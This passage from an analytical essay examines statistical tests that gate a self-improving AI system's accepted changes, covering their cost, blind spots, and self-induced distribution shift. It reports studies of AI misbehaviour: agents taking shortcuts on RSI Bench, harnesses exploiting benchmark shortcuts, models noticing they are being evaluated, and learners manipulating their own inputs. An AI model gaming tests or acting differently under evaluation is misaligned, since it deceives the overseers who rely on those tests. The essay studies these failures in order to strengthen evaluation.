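| 1 point | 6,200 | 670 | 180,000 |
| 0.5 points | 25,000 | 1,340 | 720,000 |

The third column is for a candidate that solves some extra tasks and breaks none. Such a candidate passes the exact binomial test after five wins without a loss, so the number of tasks needed grows only as one over the gain. Confirming a narrow repair therefore takes far fewer tasks than confirming a broad rewrite with the same average gain.

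### What the tasks cost

For some systems, even 25,000 tasks take little time to run. Wu and colleagues ran a test of that size on their image classifiers in about half a minute.

Testing a research agent takes far more computing time. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), from the company Scale, presents a set of AI research problems that each allow an agent up to 12 hours on an H100, a processor used for AI. Running two versions of an agent on 6,200 problems of that length would take about 149,000 processor-hours, or 17 years on one processor.

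A change to a training procedure can cost even more to test, because each observation requires a pair of training runs. If the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of one point, detecting a 0.5-point gain takes about 25 pairs, and detecting a 0.1-point gain takes about 620. No developer can afford to train its largest model 50 times to test one change to the learning rate.

### The case for a slowdown

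Suppose a system's largest faults are also the easiest to find. The system repairs those early, and later changes bring smaller gains. When the gain per change halves, each test needs four times as many tasks and the system needs twice as many changes, so confirming the same total progress takes eight times as many tasks. At 10% disagreement, confirming a two-point gain would take 1,550 tasks if it came from one change, about 12,400 if it came from two equal changes, and about 99,000 if it came from four.

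Testing candidates that end up rejected also takes computing power. A more capable system may write better candidates, but it still has to test them, and the sample needed to detect a one-point gain still depends on the noise in the scores. Progress slows unless the system finds larger gains, more efficient tests or more computing power fast enough to compensate.

Proofs do not get harder just because the gain is smaller. Proving that a rewrite saves one step in a thousand need not take longer than proving that another saves half the steps. Using a statistical gate instead of proofs therefore has a real disadvantage when gains are small.

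The weakest premise is that gains keep shrinking. A new training method or base model can make large improvements possible again. A small gain in score can also be a large gain in reliability. Going from 98% to 99%, for example, halves the number of failures.

### A rule with a performance ceiling

Cai and colleagues give part of the sceptical argument a formal version. They were concerned that a candidate might repair some failures while breaking tasks that the incumbent already solved. Their analysis uses three quantities:

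- $Z$ is the share of the incumbent's outputs that fail.
- $L$ is the part of the candidate's overall gain that comes from tasks the incumbent failed.
- $D$ is the average size of the change in score, up or down, on tasks the incumbent solved.

In the worst case every change on the solved tasks is a loss, so the candidate's true gain is at least

$$L - (1-Z)D.$$

The retention rule sets a minimum $\tau$ for the estimate of $L$ and a maximum $m$ for the estimate of $D$. The minimum must exceed $(1-Z)m$ by enough to cover the possible errors in all the estimates. Any accepted candidate then has a positive true gain, with high probability.

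This rule stops accepting changes when the incumbent gets too good. If $J$ is the incumbent's true score and $\varepsilon$ combines the possible measurement errors, the rule can accept a candidate only while

$$J < 1 - (1-Z)m - \varepsilon.$$

Suppose that each answer is either right or wrong and that $m$ is five points. An incumbent that scores 96% leaves only four points to gain from its failures, but the rule requires more than 4.8. Even with perfect measurement, the rule cannot accept a successor to an incumbent that scores above about 95.2%. A combined measurement error of five points lowers that ceiling to about 90.5%.

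The ceiling exists because the rule subtracts the whole allowance $m$, even if the candidate breaks nothing. Cai and colleagues relax it with another rule that subtracts only the estimated drop in the candidate's score on the solved tasks, plus a margin for error. Given enough data, this rule can accept a candidate that repairs half of the remaining failures and breaks nothing, even when the incumbent is above the original ceiling.

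Accepting changes on statistical evidence instead of proof still requires evaluation, which can take more runs as the incumbent's score approaches 100%. Let $u$ be the gap between that score and 100%. No candidate can gain more than $u$, so the measurement error has to shrink as $u$ does. In the design that Cai and colleagues analyse, the number of tasks and the number of repeated runs per task each grow roughly as $1/u^2$, so the total number of runs can grow as $1/u^4$.

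They also prove that any reliable procedure needs at least $Z/(10u)$ candidate runs on average in the worst case, where $u$ is the remaining gap. The number of runs must therefore rise eventually as the gap shrinks, but the bound doesn't show that the number is high. If $Z$ is 20% and $u$ is a tenth of a percentage point, the bound is only 20 runs.

Cai and colleagues also tried a gate of this kind on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. A fixed model generated 288 candidate harnesses using three methods. The target was a gain of at least five points from failed tasks, with an average change of at most 50 points on solved ones. In repeated runs on separate audit tasks, 26% to 39% of the candidates met the target, depending on the method. The gate used 48 validation tasks in each of four settings and approved only two candidates.

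Those percentages are uncertain because each audit used only 56 tasks, and some candidates probably met the target by luck. Fresh runs did confirm one rejected candidate, which had failed for lack of evidence. Its apparent gain from failed tasks in validation was 14.6 points, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8 points, below the required five.

### How to make evaluation cheaper

A gate can reach a decision without running every candidate on every task. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BranchCert, which evaluates a batch of candidates together. It scores the incumbent at most once on each task and uses that score in every comparison. It takes the tasks in random order and stops once it has found a good enough candidate or ruled them all out. It also uses results from earlier rounds to predict the score differences, then tests only what the predictions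 miss. Poor predictions require more evaluation but do not invalidate the result.

In the main experiment, a language model rewrote its own instructions in six sequences of eight rounds. Scoring the incumbent and eight candidates on 3,000 tasks would have taken 27,000 runs per round. BranchCert decided each round after reading 19.4% of these scores on average. It needed 23.2% without predictions from earlier rounds, and a method that stopped only when the verdict was certain needed 39.9%. BranchCert made no wrong decisions in 384 replays of the recorded rounds.

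On the same budget, a loop with BranchCert ran 12 rounds, while a loop that scored everything ran four. Over three starting points, the final mathematics scores averaged 92.4% with BranchCert and 86.5% with full scoring, a difference only just over twice its standard error. Each gate accepted three changes in total, so the extra rounds did not produce more accepted improvements.

BranchCert helps least when the required gain is small, which is where the sceptical argument is strongest. Wang and colleagues also tested a version without the prediction step on published model scores, using candidates close in ability to the incumbent. Compared with waiting for certainty, this version saved 57% of the cost when the required gain was ten points, but only 9% when it was two. BranchCert's guarantee also covers only the fixed set of tasks in each round. Concluding that a candidate is one point better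 on the wider population of tasks still requires that set to be large.

Running test tasks in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. The tasks usually don't depend on one another, so with enough processors a gate can run thousands at once and finish when the slowest one does. Early stopping partly conflicts with this, because a gate that starts every task immediately can't skip the ones it turns out not to need. In one trial, BranchCert took about as long as scoring every task when it began with small batches. With a larger first batch, it finished in 1,735 seconds, compared with 2,385 and 3,212 seconds for two complete runs.

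Developers can also test a training method on small models before using it on a large one. Each experiment then takes much less compute, and developers can repeat it to see how much the result depends on chance. But the test only shows an improvement in small models, and the developer has to assume it will carry over to large ones. Some methods that help small models stop helping as models grow, so important changes still need some large experiments.

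Falling AI prices also make evaluation cheaper. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a gate's tests became 13 times cheaper, the same budget could pay for enough tests to detect gains 3.6 times smaller. But the estimate is for a fixed level of performance. A self-improving system needs to test candidates at the limit of its ability, often on longer tasks, so its costs may fall more slowly.

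Bundling changes can reduce testing even more. Suppose ten changes each add half a point, together add five, and produce a combined candidate that disagrees with the incumbent on 30% of tasks. Testing the bundle takes about 740 tasks, compared with about 250,000 for ten separate tests. But the result applies only to the bundle, which may include harmful changes outweighed by good ones. If most proposed changes are worthless or harmful, a bundle of all of them may have no gain to detect.

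Accepting some mistakes can also be sensible. Suppose half of a proposer's candidates gain half a point and the rest lose half a point, with 10% disagreement in each comparison. A test with 25,000 tasks and 80% power raises the score by an average of 0.2 points per candidate. A greedy gate with 1,550 fresh tasks per candidate accepts 73% of the good candidates and 27% of the bad ones, for an average gain of about 0.12 points. The greedy gate can judge 16 candidates with the same 25,000 tasks and gain about 1.9 points, over nine times as much as the single larger test.

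This calculation excludes the resources used to write candidates, and its result depends heavily on how often the proposer produces good ones. If only one candidate in ten is good, the same greedy gate lowers the score by about 0.08 points per candidate, while the stricter test still raises it.

### Is experimental computing power a bottleneck?

A similar argument applies to AI research as a whole. Researchers need computing power both to try out ideas and to confirm that a finished candidate is better. If AI systems supplied unlimited research labour but the number of experiments stayed the same, progress might not speed up much. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster coding therefore shifts the pressure to hardware and verification.

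How much the cost of evaluation slows self-improvement depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is high, a researcher with little computing power can compensate by choosing experiments more carefully. When it is close to zero, more labour is useless without more computing power, and vice versa.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this elasticity for AI research with two models. The baseline estimate implied that labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so AI labour alone could plausibly keep accelerating progress. The other model included the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the most advanced systems, and its estimate was near zero. The data are too limited to settle which model is right, so the answer depends largely on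 whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

Later theoretical work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research. It acknowledges that computing power for experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves this out of the model.

Delays are a milder obstacle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for a lag of a few years between extra research effort and new technology, and argues that this would only postpone rapid progress. A delay that recurs in every generation has a larger effect. If each successor takes three months to train and test, and the next cannot be started until then, the system can have at most four generations a year, however quickly it designs them.

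### Evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence so far from inside a leading laboratory does not show that evaluation has halted progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

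*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from other laboratories lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check that conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for a gate to check.

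Even if the estimate is right, experiments may already be holding back much of the extra labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experimental computing power are equally important, in the sense that

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power}}.$$

Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. With experimental computing power unchanged, this would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find, which is close to the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic staff informally reported. In this model, a shortage of experiments greatly reduces the value of extra labour but does not eliminate it.

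Anthropic's experimental compute probably grew. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that more productive researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both doubled, progress would double, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but research compute also includes the experiments that come before the main training run.

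If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is weaker evidence against a bottleneck, because Anthropic may have avoided one by expanding its experiments along with its labour. It could keep doing so only while it could obtain more computing power.

### Do proposals or evaluation limit progress?

In RSI Bench, proposals appear to be the main problem. The benchmark has 45 tasks, each with a working baseline that the agent must improve. The agent is scored on how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result it closes on a hidden test. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. The best possible result is sometimes unattainable, so the model may have achieved a larger share of the improvement that was open to it.

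The agents could run a validation script as often as they liked within their time and computing budget, but Yi and Gosai report that the agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or tried to take shortcuts. An agent that stops with budget left could have run more tests, so tests that needed less time or computing would not have solved its problem.

The results for pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model, are harder to interpret. No model closed more than 6.2% of the gap there on average. The agents may have had poor ideas about pre-training, or 12 processor-hours may have allowed too few experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones. Giving the same agents ten times the computing power would help distinguish between these explanations.

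*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes another study, which suggests that weak proposals slow self-improvement. Researchers gave agents questions from unpublished machine-learning papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents could build and run experiments, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would answer the question and abandoning an approach that had failed. Choosing what evidence to collect is also part of evaluation, and more computing power does not make agents better at it.

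The smaller self-improvement loops show both problems. In the BranchCert experiment, no candidate met the required gain in 41 of the 48 rounds, even when every candidate was scored on every task, so no gate could have found one that did. In the DS-1000 trial, the gate had so little data that it rejected at least one candidate that met its target. A developer can find out which problem a loop has by running some of its rejected candidates on many fresh tasks. If many are improvements, the gate needs more data, and if few are, the money is better spent on the proposer.

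As systems get better at proposing improvements, the main difficulty may shift to evaluating them. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. As agents take on longer research projects, developers will need more and harder tasks to test them, and each task will take longer to build and run.

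## What can a passed test not say about untested conditions?

Even a developer with unlimited computing power has to choose which tasks to test, and a passed test supports a claim only about the average over the population those tasks represent. A developer who replaces a proof with a test therefore gives up protection against rare failures, losses hidden in the average, damage to properties that nobody scored, and failures in conditions the tasks did not represent.

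### Rare failures

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. It gets through all of them without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, $3/n$ is a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. Passing all 200 tasks in a test is thus compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

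A gate that compares averages is even less sensitive. If a candidate gains three points on ordinary tasks but deletes a user's files once in 10,000 tasks, a 200-task test will miss the deletions 98% of the time. If a deletion did occur during the test, it would lower the score by half a point, the same as any other failed task.

Butler and Finelli (1993) studied this problem in reliability engineering in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this limit runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, which is over a million years of testing with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

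Redundancy helps less than it seems to. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*). If a self-improving system used its earlier versions to check new ones, they would probably fail together even more often, because they share much of their code or the same language model.

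Testing faster than real time can save a lot of time, but only for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure in testing falls to 16 days. Tests of an agent whose tasks each take hours cannot be sped up this way.

After a program is changed, its earlier record no longer fully applies. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. Gaining confidence in the repaired program takes another long period without failures. By the $3/n$ rule, a developer who needs a failure rate below one in a million would need three million trials without a failure after every accepted change, unless other evidence showed that the change could not affect the failure in question.

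One response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the remaining protection. About 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands.

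Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower, confirming the difference with 80% power would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

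The robotaxi company Waymo has since come close to the smaller distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with about three crashes that caused serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. This is strong evidence of a large improvement, but Waymo gathered it while running a taxi service, so it does not show that a developer could collect as much evidence before release or repeat the process for every software change.

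### Losses hidden in an average

Suppose 90% of a coding agent's test tasks are in Python and 10% are in Rust, another programming language. A candidate gains six points on Python and loses four on Rust. Its average gain is

$$0.9 \times 6 - 0.1 \times 4 = 5 \text{ points}.$$

Accepting this candidate is not a statistical error, but it gives users who work only in Rust a worse agent. A test with 1,000 tasks would probably not reveal their loss, because only about 100 of the tasks are in Rust. If the two versions disagree on a fifth of these, the standard error for Rust is about 4.5 points, which is larger than the loss. Detecting the loss reliably takes about 770 Rust tasks, or 7,700 tasks in the original mixture.

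Waymo's results show that a real improvement can be uneven. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo had nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An average can also rise while the worst results get worse. If the incumbent scores 0.80 on every task, and the candidate scores 0.90 on 99% of tasks and zero on the rest, the candidate's average is 0.891. A zero may mean a harmless failure to finish or a deleted database. Because the scale stops at zero, both get the same score, and collecting more scores won't distinguish them. The developer has to give disasters a much larger penalty or test their frequency separately, and the $3/n$ rule limits how low a frequency that test can establish.

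### Properties that nobody scored

A candidate can also improve the measured score while damaging something else that users need, such as calibration. A system is well calibrated if the answers in which it expresses 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels. Suppose an incumbent is well calibrated and right 70% of the time, while a candidate is right 75% of the time but always expresses 99% confidence. The candidate scores higher on a test of accuracy, but users can no longer tell from its stated confidence which answers to check.

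Similarly, a coding agent may pass more tests by writing programs that work but contain security holes. It may also copy the same block of code into ten places, which works today but means that any later correction has to be made in all ten. Such duplication matters for recursive self-improvement because, when the agent is editing its own code, it makes later improvements harder. A test of current scores doesn't measure these effects, which a Gödel machine's target theorem takes into account.

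*Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents* (2026) proposes a gate for research agents that adds two checks to the statistical test. A capacity check limits growth in the agent's model, tools, memory, data access and autonomy. A domain check covers calibration, scientific constraints and the evidence behind the agent's claims. In the paper's experiments, the domain check rejected harmful edits to biomedical workflows even though those edits had passed mechanical or statistical checks.

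Extra checks need their own data and thresholds, and each one can reject good candidates. They also protect only the properties that someone thought to measure. Similarly, a proof can establish only what someone stated formally.

### Conditions outside the tested distribution

More test tasks don't help if they all come from the wrong population. Suppose every test task involves a short document, while 10% of the tasks in real use involve long ones. Two candidates, A and B, give identical answers on short documents, and both score four points higher than the incumbent there. On long documents, the incumbent and A solve every task, but B solves none.

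The gate never sees a long document, so A and B have exactly the same chance of passing, whatever rule the gate uses and however many tasks it runs. In real use, A gains 3.6 points. B's true gain is

$$0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 100 = -6.4 \text{ points}.$$

A sample from one population therefore cannot bound the error on another without some assumption about how the two are related. The problem remains even if the test population includes long documents but they are very rare. If they make up one task in a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of including one.

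Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with ordinary software. An operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use failures in one environment to predict reliability in another. With a self-improving system, such differences could also arise because the system's changes to itself can alter the tasks it receives.

Some language models show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves differently under test, its results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

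### Gains that depend on shortcuts

A candidate can pass a test on unseen tasks without getting much better at the work. In *Bad Genius*, a study of agent harnesses, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish shortcuts that work for one task from those that work across a whole benchmark. A harness that recognizes a particular question and opens the right document will fail on held-out questions. But if the benchmark usually stores the evidence in the same place, a harness that always looks there first will succeed on held-out questions too.

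Zhu and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by changing a benchmark's format while keeping its questions and answers the same. They compared each improved harness's gain over the original harness before and after the change. Comparing gains rather than scores alone accounts for the fact that the new format may be harder for every harness.

The clearest results come from Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks with planted shortcuts. One optimizer, HarnessEvolve, checks proposed changes on held-out tasks before accepting them. Its final harness gained 11.7 points on 208 new tasks in the original format. On tasks without the shortcuts, it gained only 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.7, so it may not have improved on those tasks at all.

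Zhu and colleagues' own method, CHASE, searches for format changes that eliminate a harness's gains, then requires later harnesses to keep their gains under those changes. In the original format, CHASE's final harness scored 87.2% and HarnessEvolve's scored 93.6%. Without the shortcuts, CHASE's scored 38.3% and HarnessEvolve's scored 18.3%. A gate that compared the two harnesses on the original format would therefore tend to select the worse one, and testing on more tasks in that format would only strengthen the statistical evidence for that choice.

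Tests with planted shortcuts do not measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, changing the format reduced HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8. But the test had only 21 tasks with five attempts each, so those gains amount to nine and four extra successes. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about US government financial documents, HarnessEvolve's harness scored 1.3 points above the original on held-out questions and 3.0 points below it on a separate collection of documents. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

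### Assumptions that restore part of the guarantee

A gate can draw some conclusions about new conditions if it has information about how they differ from the tested ones. One possibility is a limit on the size of the shift. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and real use assign to any set of tasks. Each paired score difference lies between −1 and 1, so

$$\mu_{\text{use}} \ge \mu_{\text{test}} - 2\eta.$$

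In the worst case, a share $\eta$ of the tasks changes from wins to losses, which lowers the gain by $2\eta$. A confirmed gain of four points is therefore safe only if $\eta$ is below 2%. Allowing for a shift of 5% would require a confirmed gain of more than ten points. The developer can't tell from the test tasks whether $\eta$ is small, so they also need data or other knowledge about real use.

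For rare failures, a limit on how much more common any task can become is more useful. If no task is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use can be at most ten times as high. The upper limit on that rate after $n$ trials without a failure then rises from $3/n$ to $30/n$, so showing that it is below one in a million takes 30 million trials instead of three million.

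Zhu and colleagues prove a related bound for shortcuts, which applies if the format changes under test, alone or in combination, remove every shortcut. Nobody can confirm this for a real benchmark whose shortcuts are unknown. The statistical margin is also large. With the 76 OfficeQA questions reserved for the final test, it is about 34 points at 95% confidence, even in the simplest case, which uses the original format and one changed format that removes every shortcut.

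#### Known reweighting

If the developer knows how common each kind of task will be in use, the gate can weight the test results to match. For example, if half of a user's tasks are in Rust, each Python task from the earlier test should count 5/9 as much as before, and each Rust task five times as much. The candidate's average gain then falls from five points to one.

This calculation relies heavily on the few Rust tasks, so it is less precise. If the results vary equally in both languages, 1,000 tasks from the original mixture give about as much information as 360 tasks from the user's own mixture. Reweighting also assumes that the Rust tasks in the test resemble the user's, and it can't make up for a group of tasks the test left out.

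Waymo uses a form of reweighting when it compares its cars with human drivers. Crash rates vary across a city, so Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to match the areas where its cars drive most. This makes the comparison fairer for those areas, but it doesn't support claims about roads the cars haven't driven on.

#### Separate tests for each group

A gate can instead require the candidate to pass a non-inferiority test in every group. As with comparisons against several earlier versions, each test can use the full 5% level, because a candidate that is unacceptably worse in any group can be accepted only if it wrongly passes that group's test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

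Requiring a candidate to pass a separate test for every group lowers power. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80% requires about 22 times as many tasks in total as a single test, assuming every group has the same variance and the same distance from the margin.

Waymo's results by city show how slowly such evidence can accumulate. Waymo (2026) reported statistically significant reductions in airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta after more than 5.4 million miles there. Crashes with serious injuries are rarer. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without one, while human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had such crashes at the human rate, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing none over that distance.

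#### Prior evidence of reliability

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with earlier reasons for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows almost nothing about a program's failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer should expect the program to run for another $t$ hours without one with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 without one is therefore 50%, and the chance of running another million is about 0.1%. Strong prior evidence can raise these figures. But an observer who concludes after 1,000 hours that a program has an even chance of running for a million more must essentially have believed it before the test started.

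A record of earlier successes is only modest evidence that the next change will be safe. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the observer started with no information about its success rate, the probability that it will succeed again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 100 accepted self-modifications without a serious fault, there would still be about a 1% chance of one in the next. This estimate also assumes that the next change is like the previous ones. If a system has safely edited its prompts 100 times, that record provides little evidence about whether its first rewrite of its memory system will be safe.

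### Does a proof avoid these problems?

A proof, like a passed test, gives no guarantee about real conditions that its axioms misdescribe. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its environment, and that this description may not match reality however careful the proof is. They thought proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such case.

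A proof still has an advantage for rare failures. A proof that a program never deletes a user's files covers even inputs so rare that a tester might never encounter them, provided that the axioms describe the file system correctly. A test on the real file system doesn't depend on those axioms and may reveal behaviour that contradicts them, but only if that behaviour occurs during the test. If a user later moves the program to a different file system, neither the proof nor the test result applies without an argument that the two systems behave alike in the relevant ways.

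## What if accepted changes alter what is being tested?

The changes a self-improving system accepts can alter its later tasks, inputs or candidates, creating conditions it wasn't tested under. This is called self-induced distribution shift. Outside events can also shift the tasks, but here each accepted change can cause another shift, so the gap between the test and real use may keep growing.

Wu and colleagues prove that if the gate makes no false acceptances, the system's true score never falls. Their theorem assumes that the gate always uses the same measure, installs exactly the version it tested, and stays within its error rate in every test. Accepted changes can undermine all these assumptions. They can also affect the quality of later candidates, which the theorem doesn't cover.

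### Users bring different tasks

Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of short jobs and 60% of long ones. It then makes three changes, each of which gains four points on short jobs and loses six on long ones. The test set keeps the original mixture, in which 10% of jobs are long, so each change gains

$$0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 6 = 3 \text{ points}.$$

A gate with enough tasks will accept all three. But as the agent gets better at short jobs, users start to trust it with more long jobs.

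| Accepted changes | Short jobs solved | Long jobs solved | Score on original mixture | Long jobs in current use | Score in current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 60% | 69% | 10% | 69% |
| 1 | 74% | 54% | 72% | 30% | 68% |
| 2 | 78% | 48% | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 82% | 42% | 78% | 70% | 54% |

The score rises by nine points on the test but falls by 15 in use. The original agent would score 63% on the final mixture of tasks, so six of the 15 points are lost only because users now bring harder tasks. The accepted changes caused the other nine. The gate made no false acceptances, and the theorem still holds for the original population of tasks, but users no longer bring tasks from that population. Cai and colleagues explicitly assume in their main results that the distribution of user tasks does not depend on the agent, and that assumption fails here.

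The mathematical theory of models that change their own data is called performative prediction, and Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in 2020. Sengupta summarizes their central result. Let $\mathcal{D}(\pi)$ be the distribution of data that results from using model $\pi$. The theory assumes that a small change to the model moves the data only a little:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\pi), \mathcal{D}(\pi')\big) \le \varepsilon \,\lVert \pi - \pi' \rVert.$$

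Here $W_1$ is a distance between distributions, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond. For a well-behaved loss function, repeated retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold that depends on the shape of the loss, and may not converge above it.

For example, suppose a shop advertises more when it forecasts high demand, so that actual demand is 10 plus half the forecast. Retraining on each month's sales produces forecasts of 10, 15, 17.5, approaching 20. A forecast of 20 produces demand of 20. If demand were 10 plus 1.2 times the forecast, the forecasts would run 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing.

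So a model that affects its own data can still settle down, but this means only that retraining no longer changes the model, which may still be a poor one. The result is also hard to apply to an agent that rewrites its own code, because programs have no natural measure of distance between them, and a one-line edit may change who uses the agent. Sengupta's system, SEA, can measure the distance between versions of its small trainable part. It counts any edit to the harness as one step, whatever its size, and uses results from deployment to estimate how the edit affects the data.

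Also in 2020, Krueger and colleagues introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's inputs that the learner itself causes, and asked when a learner will exploit such shifts. For example, a system that recommends articles can raise its accuracy by changing its readers' interests, without getting better at serving the interests they had. In the experiments, adding an outer loop that improved the learning process sometimes produced learners that exploited such shifts.

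Making future tasks easier doesn't help a change pass an acceptance test that runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, but it might help if the test compares results from before and after the change. For example, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm keeps changes that are followed by a higher rate of reward, so it could keep a change that only drove away users who brought difficult tasks.

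### Fresh data and corrections for drift

An obvious fix is to draw new test tasks from current use after each acceptance. Cai and colleagues require new data at this point for another reason. Their stored records show which tasks the old incumbent failed, and the gate has already used those records to choose its replacement.

In the coding example, fresh data would stop the third change, because the gate would test it on an even mixture of short and long jobs, where it loses a point. But the gate would still accept the second change, which gains one point while 30% of jobs are long and becomes harmful only after users respond to it. The agent would then score 63% on the even mixture, compared with 65% for the original version. Fresh tasks can miss this harm because they reflect the jobs that the incumbent attracts, and the candidate may attract different ones.

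Cai and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for such shifts. Let $J^{(k)}(A)$ be agent $A$'s expected score on the tasks in use at step $k$, and let $\Delta_k$ be the gate's lower bound on the gain from a change accepted at that step. Let $\eta_k$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the task distributions at steps $k$ and $k+1$ assign to any set of tasks. With high probability,

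$$J^{(K)}(A_K) - J^{(0)}(A_0) \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{accepted } k} \Delta_k \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \eta_k.$$

The theorem subtracts the accumulated drift from the accumulated gains. With fresh data, the coding agent makes two changes that gain three points and one point. Each moves 20% of its work from short jobs to long ones, so the theorem deducts 40 points. The score actually fell by six points, but even if the gate had measured both gains perfectly, the theorem would guarantee only that it had not fallen by more than 36.

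The deduction is large because it allows for the worst case, in which tasks that the agent always solves are replaced by tasks that it always fails. The proof still holds with a smaller deduction if the developer knows how much the agent's score varies between tasks. Here the scores on short and long jobs differ by 20 points after the first change and 30 after the second, so the two shifts lower the score by at most four and six points respectively. The bound then matches the true fall of six points.

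This correction describes the decline more accurately but doesn't prevent it. Preventing it would require the gate to accept only candidates whose guaranteed gain exceeds the largest loss that users' response could cause. Cai and colleagues note that this requires a bound on the response before developers adopt the change, which data collected afterwards cannot supply. A developer might estimate the response by releasing the candidate to a few users first, but a small or short trial may not show how everyone will eventually behave.

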